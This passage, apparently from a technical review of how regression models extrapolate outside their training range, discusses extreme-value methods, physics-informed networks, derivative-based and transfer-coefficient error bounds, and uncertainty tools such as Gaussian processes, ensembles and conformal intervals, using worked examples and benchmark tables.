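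Extreme value theory studies the largest values in a sample. One of its main results resembles the central limit theorem. For most common distributions, values above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale and γ sets how heavy the tail is. As Engelke and colleagues explain, a modeller can estimate both from moderately large observations and use them where there are few observations or none.

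Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, use this result for regression with one input. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace each input and output by a score based on how rarely the data exceed it. If the probability of a larger value is p, and p is below one half, the score is −log(2p). A value that only one case in 1,000 exceeds scores 6.2.
2. Above a high threshold, calculate these probabilities from fitted generalised Pareto distributions.
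3. Above the threshold, fit the median output score as a·x* + b·(x*)^β, where x* is the input score, a is between −1 and 1, and β is at least 0 and below 1.
4. Convert the predicted score back to an output.

If a function is increasing and has no noise, an input and its output have the same probability of being exceeded, however curved the function is. Suppose y = x² and inputs exceed x with probability 1/x² for x above 1. The largest of 1,000 training inputs is typically about 32, so x = 100 is usually outside the training range. The probability of an input above 100 is 1 in 10,000. Outputs exceed y with probability 1/y, so the output with the same probability is 10,000, which equals 100².

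The main theorem states that the relative error shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, provided that the inputs and outputs have no upper limit, their tails approach generalised Pareto distributions, and the formula in step 3 becomes exact for large scores. Buriticá and Engelke show that many models with output noise satisfy the last condition if the function behaves roughly like a power of x for large x and the noise does not have a heavier tail than the function's values. Models with input noise can satisfy it too.

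The guarantee extends farther when the tails approach their limiting form faster. In the basic version, the probability of exceeding the test input must stay above a fixed fraction of the probability of exceeding the threshold. If both tails converge fast enough, the guarantee holds at any distance. It covers only relative error, so the absolute error can still be large, such as 500 for a 5% error at a true value of 10,000.

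The toy problem fails the first requirement because no training input can exceed 2. When an input distribution has no upper limit, its support usually has no upper edge, so the method handles weak extrapolation. Buriticá and Engelke instead define extrapolation relative to the sample, since the range of observed inputs grows with sample size.

Engelke and colleagues point out that extreme-value methods, unlike domain adaptation, need only training data. However, they use only a small part of it. With 1,000 cases and a threshold at the top 5%, the tail is fitted to 50 points. The problem is harder with several inputs, because no simple family of formulas describes every way extreme values can occur together. The review also distinguishes extreme inputs from extreme outputs. Estimating a river level with a one in 1,000 chance of occurring in ordinary weather is extrapolation in the output,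 which requires different methods.

If the function changes its behaviour beyond the sample, for example by levelling off, the fitted tail cannot reveal it.

### Formulas, periodic functions and physical laws

Another option is to assume that the function follows a formula. Symbolic regression, which extrapolated best on the earlier tables of exact calculations, can search for one. But *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems* (Gonzalez and Lara, 2025) notes that symbolic regression often finds several equally valid formulas. These can give different predictions outside the training range.

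Gonzalez and Lara themselves assume only part of the formula. They study oscillating systems in which

acceleration + friction + restoring force = external force

and estimate the friction and restoring force as unknown functions. One version uses sparse regression, which selects a few terms from a list supplied by the modeller. The others use high-degree polynomials or small neural networks.

For the van der Pol oscillator, whose friction and restoring force both involve simple polynomials, the first two versions recovered the functions almost to the precision of computer arithmetic. Only the network version captured the motion of an object that alternately sticks and slips, where friction jumps. Standard sparse regression, without the assumed structure, added spurious terms to the stick-slip equation, and its simulations diverged with errors above a million. Even with the right structure,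 the networks were unreliable at positions and speeds outside the training data, so Gonzalez and Lara extended the fitted curves in straight lines.

Assuming that a function is periodic makes extrapolation possible only if the model enforces the correct period, as the exact Fourier features did in the earlier sine experiment. Networks with periodic activations, which apply a sine at each unit, can still combine waves of many frequencies, and different combinations can fit the training data equally well. Netanyahu and colleagues found that these networks still failed outside the training range in most of their tests.

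Physics-informed neural networks add a training penalty for violating a known differential equation. In the toy problem, the penalty could be the average of (y″ − 2)² over chosen values of x. If all the chosen values lie in [0, 2], nothing in training requires the network to obey the equation at x = 3. The modeller can include points outside the range, since checking the equation needs no observed values of y. Extrapolation still depends on the equation holding at those points and on training getting the network to satisfy it.

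Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, tested a physics-informed network and a recurrent network, which processes data as a sequence, on heat spreading through a rod after a sudden temperature change at one end. This problem has an exact solution at every time. They trained both networks on a middle period. Both fitted that period well but made much larger errors when extrapolating to earlier times, especially just after the temperature change.

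The difficulty is partly physical. Heat flow smooths out sharp temperature differences, so working backwards in time magnifies small errors. In a rod of length 1, with time scaled so that the diffusivity is 1, an error shaped like n half-waves grows by a factor of e^(n²π²t) over a backward step t. For t = 0.05, the factor is 1.6 for one half-wave and about 85 for three.

Yadav and colleagues also blame the way the networks represent the problem. Early on, heat penetrates to a depth proportional to the square root of time, but the recurrent network receives time itself as an input. The physics-informed network matches the temperatures at the ends of the rod only approximately, and these errors spread inwards.

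Their repairs transform the time variable, treat the boundaries more carefully and extend the predictions in small steps. The extended predictions were accurate, but during development the researchers compared the prediction at each step with the exact solution and adjusted the method until the error was small enough. They intend the resulting pattern of adjustments to guide extrapolation where no exact solution is available. The accuracy of the calibrated steps therefore does not show that the method can extrapolate without outside data.

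### Checking the assumptions inside the training range

All of these assumptions have consequences inside the training range, and a modeller can use the training data to look for violations.

| Assumption | Check inside the training range | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise | outputs vary more where the function is steeper, and percentile curves are sideways shifts of the median curve (if β = 0) | output noise whose spread changes in the same way |
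| Additive effects | changing one input has the same effect at every observed value of the others | interactions that appear only in unseen combinations |
| Short sum of products | a model fitted to the middle of the range predicts the ends | a change in the pattern past the edge |
| Regular tails | scores above the threshold follow the fitted formula | a change beyond the largest observations |
| Known formula or law | errors show no pattern, and simulations reproduce the observed motion | other formulas that fit almost as well |

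Additivity is the easiest to check if the training data contain many combinations of inputs. Single-drug tests alone cannot test it, because an interaction has no effect on their results. The input-noise assumption can also be checked, because it implies that every percentile curve matches the median curve after a sideways shift. A clear violation is stronger evidence against the assumption than a good match is for it, because output noise can be chosen to produce the same distributions at every training input. Tail assumptions are harder to check because few observations lie above the threshold.

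A small training error is weak evidence that a formula is correct. Gonzalez and Lara fitted two models to the same data, one in which friction depends on position and one in which it depends on speed, and both could have low training errors. Only the correct model reproduced the motion when they ran it forward as a simulation. This simulation test is stricter than checking training error, but it cannot test the formula at positions and speeds that the data don't cover.

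Physical laws have an advantage in extrapolation because, unlike formulas found by searching the training data, they can have independent support from other experiments, including some outside the training range. For example, astronomers had confirmed Kepler's third law for planets far from the Sun long before anyone fitted a regression to planets close to their stars.

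## Can the error outside the range be bounded before labels exist there?

The training data alone cannot bound the error in a prediction of f(4), because the functions x² + c·max(0, x − 2)² fit the data equally well whatever the value of c. Any bound therefore depends on an assumption. In two recent methods, the assumption is explicit. One limits the function's derivatives, and the other limits the set of functions that the model's error can belong to. More familiar tools, such as the standard deviation of a Gaussian process, also depend on assumptions, but these are easier to overlook.

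### Limits on derivatives

Pfister and Bühlmann assume that, outside the support, the q-th derivative of f in every direction stays between the smallest and largest values it takes on the support. The modeller picks the order q. Choosing q = 1 limits the slope, and q = 2 limits the curvature.

Taylor's theorem turns this assumption into an interval. With one input, for any point x₀ in the support,

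f(x) = f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀) + … + f⁽q⁾(ξ)(x − x₀)^q / q!

where ξ is an unknown point between x₀ and x. The values of f on the support determine every term except the last. Replacing the unknown derivative with its smallest and largest values on the support gives a lower and an upper limit for f(x). Each x₀ gives valid limits, so the method keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

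In the toy problem, the slope of x² on [0, 2] runs from 0 to 4. Starting from x₀ = 2, where the function equals 4, the first-order limits at x = 4 are

4 + 0·2 = 4 and 4 + 4·2 = 12

No other x₀ gives tighter ones. The interval from 4 to 12 misses the correct value of 16, because the slope of x² keeps rising after x = 2 and reaches 8 at x = 4. With q = 2 the method succeeds. The curvature is 2 everywhere on the support, so both limits are

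4 + 4·2 + 2·2²/2 = 16

The second-order assumption also excludes every rival function, since their curvature jumps to 2 + 2c at x = 2.

The choice of q therefore matters a lot, and no choice works for every function. All derivatives of eˣ keep growing, so the assumption fails at every order. At x = 4, where eˣ is 54.6, the upper limit from data on [0, 2] is 22.2 for q = 1 and 36.9 for q = 2. Higher orders raise the limit towards 54.6, but it always stays below that value. A hold-out test can expose some bad choices. If the modeller withholds the inputs above 1.5 in the toy problem, the first-order upper limit at x = 2 is 3.75, which is below the observed value of 4.

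For a single prediction, Pfister and Bühlmann recommend the midpoint of the interval, which minimizes the worst-case squared error over all functions that satisfy the assumption. With q = 1, the midpoint at x = 4 is 8.

The modeller has to estimate the function and its derivatives from noisy data. The procedure accepts predictions from any regression method and estimates the derivatives by fitting local polynomials, with weights from a random forest. With several inputs, it handles only order q = 1, because higher orders would take too much computation. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the estimated bounds converge to the true ones if the estimates of the function and its derivatives converge throughout the support.

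Their simulations used two or eight inputs between −2 and 2, and left a quarter of each input's range out of the training data. The true function depended only on the first input and consisted of four straight pieces, with slopes that satisfied the first-order assumption. In 22 of the 50 simulations with two inputs and 1,600 training points, the lower and upper limits practically coincided even outside the support. This happens when the gap lies in the middle of the range and the function is steepest there, because a straight line is then the only way to climb from one edge of the gap to the other without exceeding the cap on the slope.

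The width of the interval also works as a warning signal. Half of the test points in these simulations were outside the support. When Pfister and Bühlmann sorted the points by distance to the nearest training point, the error rose sharply after the first 50%. When they sorted by the width of the interval, the error stayed low for about the first 75%. The width does better because a point can lie far from the training data along an input that has no effect on the output.

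They also tested 80% prediction intervals on two real data sets, predicting the dry mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown and the age of abalones from their size and weight. They divided each data set into eight parts, either at random or in order of crown area or shell length, and held out each part in turn. Standard intervals from quantile forests and quantile networks had good coverage on the random splits but contained too few outcomes on some of the ordered splits. The versions with derivative limits avoided this shortfall but were somewhat wider than necessary. This supports the assumption for these two data sets, within the range of recorded sizes.

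### The transfer coefficient

Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, ask how much larger the error can be in a new region than in the training region. Let g = f − f̂ be the model's error as a function of x, and suppose that g belongs to a known class of functions. The transfer coefficient is the largest value, over all non-zero g in the class, of

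(average of g² over the new region) / (average of g² over the training region)

Multiplying the mean squared error in the training region by this coefficient gives an upper limit on the mean squared error in the new region.

If every function in the class is a weighted sum of fixed features, g(x) = w·φ(x), the coefficient has an exact formula. Let B be the matrix of average products of pairs of features over the training region, and A the same matrix for the new region. The two averages are then wᵀAw and wᵀBw, and their largest ratio is the largest λ for which

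Av = λBv

has a non-zero solution v. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves.

Take straight lines, with training inputs uniform on [0, 2] and new inputs uniform on [3, 4]. Writing the error as g(x) = a + b(x − 1), the averages are

training region: a² + b²/3

new region: a² + 5ab + 19b²/3

A constant error (b = 0) has a ratio of 1. An error proportional to x − 1 has a ratio of 19, because it is small near the middle of the training range and keeps growing outside the range. The largest ratio for any line is 19.99. So if the true function is a straight line and the fitted line has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on [0, 2], its error on [3, 4] is at most √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45.

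Calculating the coefficient requires knowing where the new inputs will fall, but it doesn't require outputs from either region. For example, the coefficient for straight lines at the single point x = 4 is 28. Calculating the training error in the bound still requires labelled training data.

The bound can fail badly if the error is not in the class. In the toy problem, the least-squares line has the error (x − 1)² − 1/3, which is quadratic. Its mean square on [0, 2] is 0.089, so the coefficient for straight lines, 20, gives a bound of 1.8 on [3, 4], where the actual mean squared error is 38.1. The coefficient for quadratics, 448, gives a valid bound of 39.8. A larger class is safer but gives a weaker bound, which for cubics is about 995.

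No useful coefficient exists for an unrestricted neural network. A single ReLU unit can compute max(0, x − 2), which is zero throughout a training range that ends at x = 2 and positive beyond it, so the ratio of error outside the range to error inside it can be infinite.

### An earlier bound for polynomials

Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) proved in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* that ratios of this kind exist for polynomials even when the training and test regions don't overlap. Their theorem compares both distributions with a third that covers them, such as the uniform distribution on an interval containing both regions, rather than requiring bounded importance weights.

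The proof relies on the fact that if a low-degree polynomial is very close to zero on a large part of an interval, it is small on the whole interval. A small error on [0, 2] therefore limits the error on [3, 4], although the limit weakens quickly as the degree rises.

For regions with uniform inputs, Wei and colleagues write the resulting coefficient as

(2d)^(2d) · ρ_Q · ρ_P^(2d)

where d is the degree, and ρ_P and ρ_Q are the size of the covering region divided by the sizes of the training region and the new region. In the toy problem, [0, 4] covers both regions, so ρ_P = 2 and ρ_Q = 4.

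| Class of errors | Coefficient from the eigenvalue problem | Coefficient from the volume formula |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 20 | 64 |
| Quadratics | 448 | about 16,000 |
| Cubics | about 11,200 | about 12 million |

The volume formula is looser because it uses only the sizes of the regions. The original theorem also contains a constant that Kalavasis and colleagues don't specify, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing that a finite bound exists.

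One example fits a degree-20 polynomial and a six-layer ReLU network to the function sin(2πx)·sin(2πy) on a rectangle. The polynomial continued the pattern correctly over a significant part of the surrounding area, while the network failed completely. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this example because sines are not polynomials.

### Predicting an unseen phase

Wei and colleagues tested their coefficient on five physical systems that change abruptly at a critical point. In the simplest, a model learns the free energy of a magnet as a function of temperature and magnetisation. The free energy has one minimum, at zero magnetisation, above the critical temperature, but two below it, and the magnet settles into one of the two. They trained the models on temperatures from 2 to 3, in units where the critical temperature is 1.5, and used them to predict the free energy from 1 to 2.

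The other systems were a mixture of two substances that separates on cooling, an electron interacting with vibrations in a crystal (a polaron), a fluid heated from below, and laboratory measurements of a superconductor. The team trained and validated each model on a total of 2,000 points from one phase, and chose all settings using that phase alone. Random Fourier features approximate a kernel method using a fixed set of sines with random frequencies. The table gives the mean absolute error in the new region as a percentage of the standard deviation of the true values there.

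| System | Polynomial | Random Fourier features | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 28.8 |
| Superconductor | 11.9 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 23.1 |
| Polaron | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 39.5 |
| Mixture | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 36.5 |
| Heated fluid | 11.2 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

On the first four systems, all three fixed-feature methods beat the network by a wide margin. They also located the critical point to within 5% in the four systems where the comparison was possible, while the network's estimates were off by 11% to 34%.

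The network did best on the heated fluid because its behaviour outside the training range happened to match the fluid's. The models were trained on strong heating, where the fluid circulates, and predicted the temperature at each height under weaker heating. Once the heating is too weak for circulation, the temperature profile no longer depends on the heating's strength. The network's tanh units level off outside the training range, so its predictions also stopped changing. However, it located the start of circulation less accurately than the other methods, with an error of 10.8% compared with 2.1% to 5.0%.

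The regression models could extrapolate across the magnet's phase transition because the free energy changes smoothly with temperature, even though the position of its minimum changes abruptly. The coefficient of one term in the free energy formula passes through zero at the critical temperature, and a polynomial can follow that trend. The experiments therefore do not show that regression can predict a break in the function being fitted.

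Wei and colleagues built more physics into a network by giving it the correct dependence on magnetisation and letting small networks learn how the coefficients vary with temperature. It got the same term wrong, because the coefficient that should have changed sign never did. The error was 22.1%, still almost three times that of the polynomial.

For polynomials and random Fourier features, the eigenvalue bound stayed above the measured error ratio at every training-set size, while the volume formula was many orders of magnitude higher. As the team moved the training region away from the transition, the bound grew roughly as a power of the distance. For random Fourier features with fixed frequencies, they also prove a limit that does not depend on distance, because sines stay bounded, but this limit can be very large.

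These bounds held even though, in most cases, the error belonged only approximately to the chosen class. Wei and colleagues say the class contains the true function exactly only for the magnet, but their formula for the magnet divides by temperature, so a polynomial in temperature only approximates it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the agreement, which is an empirical result for five smooth functions.

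Many features are nearly redundant within a narrow training region, which makes the matrix B almost singular. The software adds a small number to B's diagonal to keep the solution stable. This can only lower the computed coefficient, so it may understate the worst case.

### Gaussian processes and ensembles

Many regression methods produce their own uncertainty estimates, which require no extra work and no labels from the new region. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares four of them on a function of one variable: a Gaussian process, conformal prediction, a Bayesian neural network and an ensemble. Their error bands were similar inside the training range but visibly different outside it, where each band reflects the method's assumptions as well as the data.

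A Gaussian process gives correct probabilities if the true function is a random draw from its prior. In the phase-transition experiments, its variance was a good estimate of the squared error inside the training region. Outside that region, the variance rose and fell in the same places as the squared error but was about ten times too small for the magnet and five times too small for the superconductor. Wei and colleagues conclude that the variance can be used to find where predictions fail, but not to estimate how large the errors are.

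Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering data sets. Five of the data sets required extrapolation, such as predicting the strength of concrete more than 28 days old from younger samples, or a power plant's output on days hotter than any in training. The other two involved a new type of engine fault and a sensor's first winter. Each method's intervals were meant to contain 95% of outcomes. The table gives averages over all seven data sets for six of the methods, with interval width as a share of the full range of outputs.

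| Method | Coverage on ordinary test data | Coverage after the shift | Width after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Gaussian process with conformal correction | 96% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees with conformal intervals | 96% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Boosted trees with a normal distribution (NGBoost) | 88% | 40% | 0.15 |

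On the five extrapolation tests alone, average coverage was 46% across the 11 methods that always return an interval.

The Gaussian processes had the best coverage partly because their intervals were so wide, and the width depended on the kernel. On data from a ship's gas turbine, a squared-exponential kernel covered every outcome, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of outputs, too wide to be useful. Choosing kernels on the training data reduced coverage to 80% on that dataset but raised it from 8% to 48% on data about the heating needs of buildings. Lawal and colleagues found that improvements on validation data from the training region had a rank correlation of 0.33 with improvements on ordinary test data, but only 0.04 with improvements on the hardest shifts.

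An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several separately trained models differ. Outside the support, the predictions can be similar and all be wrong. In the toy problem, ReLU networks that fit x² closely on the training range all predict about 12 at x = 4, so the measured uncertainty is small even though the error is about 4.

Disagreement within an ensemble is more useful for ranking predictions by their likely error than for bounding that error. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, the rank correlation between the ensemble's interval width and its actual error was typically 0.65, but the intervals contained only 60% of outcomes. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) reports that when a model trained on one fusion device was applied to another, the ensemble's spread rose with the error, but the intervals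 were too narrow for the cases farthest from the training data. Even the ranking may fail at extreme distances. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) suggests that the models' predictions can converge there, so that the ensemble underestimates its uncertainty.

### Distance to the training data

A distance measure does not depend on the fitted model, so it is unaffected by the model's overconfidence. The simplest is the distance to the nearest training input. The Mahalanobis distance is also common. Andonovikj and colleagues use it to decide when their trees switch to Gaussian processes, and their default threshold is set so that 99% of the training points in a leaf fall below it. The Mahalanobis distance is measured from the centre of the data, so it can miss a gap. If training inputs fill [0, 1] and [3,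 4] equally, the point x = 2 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

Distance from the training data limits the error only if the slope is also limited, as in the earlier Lipschitz bounds. Without a limit on slope, a point close to the data can have a large error, and distant points can be easy to predict. Rocha and colleagues built an example in which the output repeats with a period of 2π and the training data cover 61% of one period. For about 56% of the distant test points, subtracting whole periods gives a point inside the training range, so anyone who knew the period could predict them exactly. Neither distance nor ensemble disagreement contains information about the period. A detector based on distance to the nearest training point rejected the predictable points along with the other distant points. The predictable points were farther from the training data on average (1.16 compared with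 0.82), and the ensemble disagreed more about them.

Some methods use distance to widen the model's own intervals. *SPARC* (2026), a system for materials discovery, multiplies a Gaussian process's standard deviation by a factor between one and four, based on three distance measures. The upper limit is a design choice. The earlier Gaussian process has a prior standard deviation of 1.8 and a prediction that returns to 0. If its standard deviation is multiplied by four, the error at x = 4 is 2.2 standard deviations instead of about nine, but the error at x = 6, where the true value is 36, is still five.

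### Conformal intervals

Of these methods, conformal prediction has the strongest guarantee inside the training distribution. If new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out cases that set the interval's width, a 95% interval contains the new output at least 95% of the time, no matter how poor the model is.

The held-out errors come from inside the training range, so they are not a reliable guide to the errors outside it. In the toy problem, 95% of the errors of the line 2x − 2/3 on [0, 2] are below 0.57. The conformal interval at x = 4 is therefore 7.3 ± 0.57, while the correct value is 16. In the building data, models trained on buildings with glazing of up to 25% were used to predict the heating needs of buildings with 40%. Conformal intervals around tree-based predictions contained only 3% to 4% of the outcomes, because the trees predicted the same heating needs at 40% glazing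 as at 25%.

The weighted version, which needs the ratio of test density to training density, can return an infinite interval. It did so for 98% of the points in the five extrapolation tests, which is the right result when the held-out data contain nothing comparable. But on the concrete dataset it gave finite intervals for 3% of the points, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

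Other conformal methods widen the interval with distance from the training data. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) trains on 40 noisy samples of y = x³ between −4 and 4 and predicts from −8 to 8. Its band contained the observations even far outside the training range, while that of a Bayesian mixture of networks did not. This result does not show that the band would contain other functions that fit the same data.

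Collecting a few labels in the new region is a more direct check, but a small sample can be misleading. Wei and colleagues estimated the magnet's extrapolation error from randomly placed labelled points. With 20 points, the estimate was less than half the true error more often than not, and the downward bias disappeared only with several hundred points. This is probably because large errors were concentrated in a small part of the region, which a small sample often misses.
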